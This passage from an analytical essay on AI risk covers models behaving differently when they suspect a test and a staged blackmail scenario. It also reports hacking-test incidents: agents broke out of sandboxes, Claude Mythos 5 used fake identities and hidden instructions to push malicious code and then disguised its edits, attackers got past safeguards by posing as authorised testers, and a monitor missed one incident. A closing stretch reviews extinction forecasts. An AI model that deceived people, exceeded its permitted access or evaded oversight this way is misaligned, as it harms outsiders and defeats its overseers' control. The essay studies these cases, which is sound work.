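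Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to estimate how likely a hidden goal is and concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the covered models' own training and assessments of those models' behaviour. Two of them support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Combining the four justifies more confidence only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine more than one.

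The outside check on this conclusion was limited. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they explain that they worked only from the company's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

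Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and obscures the real issues. This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage of cheating agents, but a system can have a lasting goal without being like a person.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Newer models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and this could bias the results in either direction. Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r* its rate in the others. Researchers measure

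*qt* + (1 − *q*)*r*

but they want to know *r*, assuming that the model never suspects a test in real use. Suppose it suspects one in half of the test runs:

| Model | Rate when it suspects a test | Rate when it does not | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well for examiners | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Plays along with a fiction | 20% | 2% | 11% |

The two models get the same score, although one is ten times as dangerous in real use as the other.

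In a 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, though the runs that seemed most real to Claude may also have differed in other ways.

In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It was also the only model that often concealed its interference, which it did in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to mean much, but if the model responded as if the project were fictional, the results overstate how dangerous it is.

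Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A model's willingness to do something in a supposed simulation can therefore be dangerous, because *r* no longer describes everything the model does in the real world.

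Researchers can set aside runs in which a model mentions a test. Lynch and colleagues did this when choosing their main examples, but they acknowledge that a model may suspect a test without writing it down. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before release can detect a system that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only in use. That is true by definition, but a real model would have to recognise every test to escape detection this way.

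### The objection that contrived scenarios invite misconduct

Anthropic's researchers wrote the blackmail scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the shutdown. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody who could overrule him was available, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic says that models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when these were available. A sceptic can reasonably reply that a model trained on a vast number of stories will recognise emails about an affair and a shutdown as a familiar plot, and continue it with blackmail.

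Lynch and colleagues also looked for failures, adjusting their scenarios against particular models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario in which it would fail. Their method can show that a failure is possible, but it can't be used to rank the models or estimate how common the failure is outside the laboratory.

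The objection is weaker against tests of cheating. Real software projects contain faulty tests, and clearing a shared disk is a routine office task. Misconduct also sometimes extends beyond the simulated scenario. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a UK safety test took unauthorised actions online.

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only how often a model misbehaves once it is in a tempting situation. Real harm also depends on how often such situations arise. Nobody has measured how often real work puts an agent in a position like Alex's, but suppose it happened in one task in ten million and agents did 100 million tasks a day. There would then be ten such situations a day. A model with a 96% blackmail rate would attempt blackmail nine or ten times a day, and one with a 1% rate about once every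 ten days.

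## Incidents with AI systems outside the laboratory

Real incidents affect real people and companies, so they avoid the main weakness of staged tests, where both are fictional. One well-documented incident proves that something can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or unreported. Future incidents could also be worse than any so far.

The incident rate a company finds in its own records depends heavily on what it counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems, covering six test runs, or one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents covered seven runs, or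 one per 69 million transcripts. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use, where few people ask Claude to hack anything.

### People who used AI to attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known misuse case, a 2025 spying operation that Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences, and Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work by itself.

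That percentage measures the share of the labour done by Claude. The hackers still chose the targets and approved the important steps, and they got into only a small number of the organisations. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The case shows that an agent can do most of the work in a real attack, but it doesn't show how much uplift the agent provided. State-sponsored groups already have skilled hackers, and without a control group, nobody knows how many of the same targets this one would have breached without AI.

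Criminals have used AI in similar ways. In August 2025 Anthropic described one who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The company's next large review of misuse, in September 2026, covered many more cases. An index entry for it lists 37 code names like the one Anthropic gave the Chinese group. The number partly reflects how hard Anthropic looked. A company can also check only its own systems, so it has no record of what people do with models they have downloaded.

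Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which AI helped someone cause biological harm. In the closest case, Anthropic blocked scientists because it judged that their use of Claude could support weapons development. Blocking a user before any harm occurs may prevent an attack or interrupt legitimate research, and outsiders can't tell which.

### The UK test of July 2026

The clearest autonomy case began in a government laboratory. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both were common practice in tests of a model's maximum capabilities, but the public doesn't get models in this form.

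In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents reused that agent's accounts.

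The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in a sealed-off environment. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

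AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions in those nine runs affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. This only partly explains what happened, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise within them.

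#### The replay

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this were an honest mistake, the remedy would be clearer instructions and a better-isolated test. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident from just before the malicious code was added, with a simulator in place of the internet.

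An agent on a long task works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to this summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would say more often than not, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked. With 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

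Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were bad. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a settings file for Claude, although plenty of human programmers use Claude. All the errors like this that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let it continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

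The team then tried eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The result of zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks because, when the model held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. The same was true of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well go ahead. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the simulator was making up the results of its actions.

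According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newest Claude models did better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models raised it far more often. Until somebody finds a test that those models don't recognise, their lower figures are weak evidence that they would leave a real maintainer alone.

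### Agents that reached other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the online library of AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month and later a fourth. In Anthropic's cases a configuration error had left the internet connection open, so its model Claude didn't have to break out of anything, although news reports often describe these incidents as escapes too. Properly isolating the tests would probably have been enough to contain Claude, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated the isolation they had.

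Anthropic's four incidents differ a good deal in what the model seems to have understood:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
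- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped attacking when it discovered the error, though in most reruns it kept going.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic also ran the transcripts through a monitoring program that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The program missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the targets as simulated, as Claude's reasoning had described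 them. The filters on the publicly available Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

Mythos 5 also looked for money to get a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It tried to use other people's logins for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. This is a small real example of a system seeking resources because they were useful for its task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But it sought them only for the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned one in any of the four incidents. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, both of which AISI saw in its own test.

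The European Commission is treating the incidents as a possible failure by the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. These requests, the first under the Commission's new powers, cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

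By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open separate investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, but a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the AI Act could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests before release, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

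### Whose goal, whose actions, and who could intervene

The three-part test puts the 2025 spying operation under misuse and the others under autonomy, but none of them fits perfectly.

| Case | Which person chose the harm? | Who carried it out? | Who could have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | The hackers | Mostly Claude | The hackers, Anthropic or the targets |
| UK test, 2026 | Nobody | Mostly Mythos 5 | AISI, or the maintainer by refusing |
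| Anthropic's four incidents | Nobody | Claude models | Anthropic and its testing partner, if they had noticed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI's models | OpenAI or Hugging Face |

The testers bear some responsibility for these attacks. They didn't want outsiders to come to harm, but they told the models to hack something and removed the filters that might have stopped them. In AISI's test and in all four of Anthropic's incidents, somebody could have prevented the attacks by closing an internet connection. These cases fit the category of organisational risk at least as well as they fit "rogue AI".

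The first row is also less clear than it looks. The hackers got Claude to attack real companies by telling it the work was an authorised test. In the UK case, Mythos 5 came up with much the same excuse on its own. A model that readily accepts that its targets are legitimate is therefore easier for criminals to misuse and more likely to do harm without their involvement. Training it to weigh such evidence honestly should reduce both risks.

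Opus 4.7's attack comes closest to an honest mistake. Unlike Mythos 5, the model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the agents fits the purest case of autonomy risk, in which an AI system conceals a lasting goal of its own. AISI's agents deceived strangers to finish the exercise AISI had set, but none tried to attack AISI's own systems.

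### Whether small incidents predict large ones

No one is known to have died in any of these incidents. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed 13 people, and a global catastrophe, as the forecasting tournament defined it, would kill more than 800 million. That gap is too wide to extrapolate reliably from the small cases, for the same reason that past terrorist attacks are a poor guide to how many people a contagious weapon could kill.

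Industrial safety specialists have long tried to use small accidents to predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every serious workplace injury there were about 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. But BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on everyday injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so counting them gave little warning. Small accidents are useful predictors when a large one would have the same cause and would need only one more safeguard to fail.

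By that standard, the AI incidents are a warning about larger cyberattacks, because the cause would be the same: an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task and explains away signs that it is hurting someone. In the UK case, the safeguard that worked was a maintainer who read the code carefully, and more convincing fake identities might have deceived that maintainer. Like the false alarms of the Cold War, the case can be taken as evidence that the checks work or that they nearly failed.

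These incidents are a much weaker warning about extinction. Hacking by itself meets few of RAND's four requirements for causing extinction, and these agents stopped when somebody ended the run. The 2025 hackers did target chemical manufacturers, but to spy on them. The incidents provide almost no evidence of biological risk, because an agent that can break into a database still can't grow a virus.

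All the autonomy cases here also come from hacking tests, usually with safeguards off, and AISI reported in August that it had no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. One condition for such behaviour, a model doubting that its work is real, does occur in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found its models' reasoning referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal use. Most of those cases were presumably harmless, since the doubt matters only when the model is doing something dangerous. An agent that harmed outsiders during a routine office task, or worked to stay running after its task was over, would be much stronger evidence of autonomy risk than another break-in during a hacking test.

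## What experts and forecasters estimate

Estimates of the chance that AI, a pandemic or a nuclear war will end humanity this century rely on judgement, either one person's or many people's combined, because no record, model or experiment provides the figure. Most groups that have given figures rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction. But in one forecasting tournament, participants' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to more than one in three.

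### Toby Ord's figures

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. His total for all risks, including unforeseen ones, was 1 in 6.

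Ord reached these figures by weighing evidence rather than by calculation. For AI, he started from a common view among AI researchers that there was about a 50% chance of building systems within the century that outperform people at almost every task. His total risk of 10% then implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if such systems are built, which reflects his judgement of how hard they would be to align. He kept his nuclear figure low because there is no known way for present arsenals to cause extinction.

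Ord rounded most of the figures to the nearest power of ten and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that factor gives about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. The ranges for AI and pandemics overlap, so by his estimates either could be the greater risk, while the whole range for nuclear war is below both.

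Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, doubts that anyone can know such numbers to within a factor of three. He also finds it unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord's chapter mostly describes an AI that seizes control, but it also mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems and a slow slide into a future that AI runs. Ord's estimate, the most quoted figure for AI risk, may therefore include some misuse.

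In his 2024 talk, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because the changes were small relative to how coarsely he had rounded his estimates. He found the shift to language models encouraging in some ways because they learn a lot about human values from what people write and don't have to act as agents. He also welcomed governments' new interest in AI safety, but thought a race between the world's largest companies had made things worse. Companies have since turned language models into agents, so his point about agents is out of date.

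Ord had few earlier estimates to compare with his. The main one was the 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used for their biological estimate. According to figures collected by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median answers for extinction by 2100 were 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Ord ranked the three risks in the same order, but he put the risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war, compared with five times in the survey.

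### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect estimates from people who had debated one another. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. The organisers next combined the two groups in mixed teams, and finally showed each team the arguments of another.

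Forecasting contests normally pay whoever turns out to be right, but nobody can collect a prize after extinction, and many of the participants will be dead by 2100. The organisers therefore paid for persuasive arguments, for accuracy on questions that would be settled sooner, and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Here, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

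| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert figure for each danger comes from specialists in that danger: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear war and only seven for pathogens. The last row comes from a separate question, so it isn't the sum of the others. The Lancet commission later used the tournament's figures in its own ranking.

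#### Nuclear war or AI first

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly what share of catastrophes they expected to end that way:

- AI: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%
- Nuclear war: 0.074 / 4 ≈ 2%
- Engineered pathogens: 0.01 / 0.8 ≈ 1%

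A ratio of two medians may not match what any one person believed, but the differences are large. They fit the argument that a hostile AI, unlike a disease or a nuclear winter, could seek out survivors.

The specialists' figures give 25% for AI, 7% for nuclear war and 33% for engineered pathogens. So superforecasters and specialists disagree far more about the effects of a terrible engineered pandemic than about whether one will happen.

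When the institute asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among these dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, including the superforecasters, who thought extinction from AI very unlikely. After the tournament, superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had not yet spent anything on them, and gave nuclear war the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded in 2022, not that it deserved the most money overall.

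#### The figures for pathogens

The biological estimates are the weakest in the table. The organisers feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about pandemics of this size only in surveys before and after the tournament, without debate or written reasons. Fourteen biology specialists, more than half of them graduate students, answered the first survey, and seven answered the second. Between the surveys, superforecasters cut their estimated probability of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the specialists slightly raised theirs.

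Williams writes that every group considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. This seems inconsistent with the specialists' medians, because the seven biologists' 1% is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55%.

The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than superforecasters did, but their median forecast for attacks killing over 100,000 by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests they may not have connected the small events with the large ones, or may have had another route in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were thinking of AI releasing a pathogen, part of their pandemic figure is AI autonomy risk.

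The participants did debate a smaller disaster, a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. For natural diseases, the teams most often took a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year from history. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one such disease by 2100 would be about

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 ≈ 21%

Superforecasters gave 3.6% and the specialists 8.1%, mainly because they thought modern medicine had made such diseases much less likely. They had no comparable record for engineered pathogens, for which superforecasters gave 4% and the specialists about 10%.

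#### The figures for nuclear war

The two groups agreed most closely on the chance that nuclear weapons will be used. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the four specialists who answered gave 4.5%. Over eight years, 4% is about 0.5% a year, close to the 0.6% that the Jeffreys rule gives when applied to the years since 1945.

Specialists and forecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The specialists' estimate was twice the forecasters' for a catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of this gap to disagreement about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team noted that many of the scientists behind the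 models that predict the most severe effects had campaigned for arms control, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning had influenced their science or resulted from it.

### Why debate did not bring agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people on either side changed their minds over four months of argument, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if everyone had weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, which is easier to get away with when nobody will check the forecast for decades.

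Some of the failure had practical causes. The teams argued mostly in written comments, and participants later complained of hastily written notes and of waiting a week or more for feedback. The organisers encouraged people to work on many of the 59 questions, which left little time for the few they disagreed on most. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

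Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, found that many of the others attributed recent AI progress to hype. According to his account in *The Extinction Tournament*, he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In 2022 he had little evidence that might have changed the sceptics' minds. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, but when the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, most of them did not change their estimates.

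Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and still six times as high after it. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

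General outlook also seems to affect people's estimates. Those who gave high figures for AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, even though the evidence for the three dangers has little in common. A gloomy temperament would raise all three figures together, which is a reason to trust a person's ranking of the dangers more than the estimates themselves.

Reciprocal scoring gives some support to the superforecasters. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for the whole group. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may not show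 that they are better at predicting the future.

### The 2025 accuracy check

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. None was about extinction, but they covered AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's answers improved accuracy considerably, a good reason to prefer group medians to any one person's figure.

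Although the two groups' scores were equal, experts did better on AI and superforecasters did better on climate technology. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated climate technology, experts by more. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts therefore seem to be too optimistic about some technologies, but their optimism made their AI forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'.

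#### Whether the error carries over to risk

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter, so comparing track records does not yet settle the argument.

Underestimating AI progress should still affect one part of the risk estimates, the chance that powerful AI arrives in time to do harm by 2100. The answers about AI arriving by 2070 give a rough idea of how much. If superforecasters became certain that it would arrive by then, their extinction estimate would be about 4.4 times as high. If their estimate for catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13% to about 9%, more than twice their figure for nuclear war. They made no such forecast, and underestimating AI's performance at an olympiad doesn't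 mean they should be certain about 2070. But their ranking of nuclear war above AI may depend on expecting slower AI progress than has already occurred.

The error is much weaker evidence about the other steps in the argument. An AI that wins a mathematics medal is more capable than superforecasters expected, but that doesn't make it more likely to have harmful goals, and it still has to get past the people who would try to stop it. Someone who gave a 1% chance of extinction *if* powerful AI arrived can accept the results of the check and keep that estimate.

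### Estimates since the tournament

#### Nuclear war and epidemics

The institute has since studied nuclear war and AI-enabled epidemics separately. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

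These answers are hard to reconcile with the tournament's. Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the toll that counts as a global catastrophe, so a nuclear disaster of that size should be much more likely. Yet superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1.83% chance of a full nuclear catastrophe by 2050, nearly twice what the later group gave for the smaller disaster by 2045. The five-year difference in deadlines and the partly different participants hardly explain this. A twofold difference between such estimates probably means little.

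In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists at solving written laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but it had roughly done so by the time the study came out. The experts thought safeguards on AI models and checks on people ordering synthetic DNA could together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

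*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result using a different method. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and helped them plan its release, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Five superforecasters and six experts reviewed the calculation and gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is less than a five-hundredth of the death toll of a global catastrophe.

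#### The AI panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the broadest recent figures. It surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. This threshold is far below extinction, since a single severe cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone.

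For a global catastrophe, the institute described two futures to the panel. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

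If AI progresses rapidly, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid-progress scenario and about 30% in the slow one. For these experts, whether AI is the largest global danger depends mostly on how fast it improves in the next few years.

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022, before ChatGPT. Experts have not obviously become more pessimistic after four years of unexpectedly fast progress, although the two panels consist of different people and the tournament didn't tell its experts how fast to assume AI would improve. Some of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophic one could occur.

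#### People who work on AI

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question combines two very different outcomes, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely and might not be bad.

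AI researchers as a whole are less worried. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median chance they gave of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents to the latest survey of the field wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. This doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher might want a slowdown over a 2% risk of extinction or over unemployment.

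The figure that reached the most people came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, in September 2026. After a colleague resigned and accused the company of recklessness, Hubinger reportedly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). He reportedly considers the current risk low and was describing a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). His ten-year estimate is still more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for 78 years.

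Other researchers backed the warning. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

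Prominent people in AI disagree widely about how likely it is to cause doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates that include 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, is one of the few to compare the dangers directly, and he thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton says any such number is a wild guess, which presumably includes his own.

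### Who answers, and how the question is put

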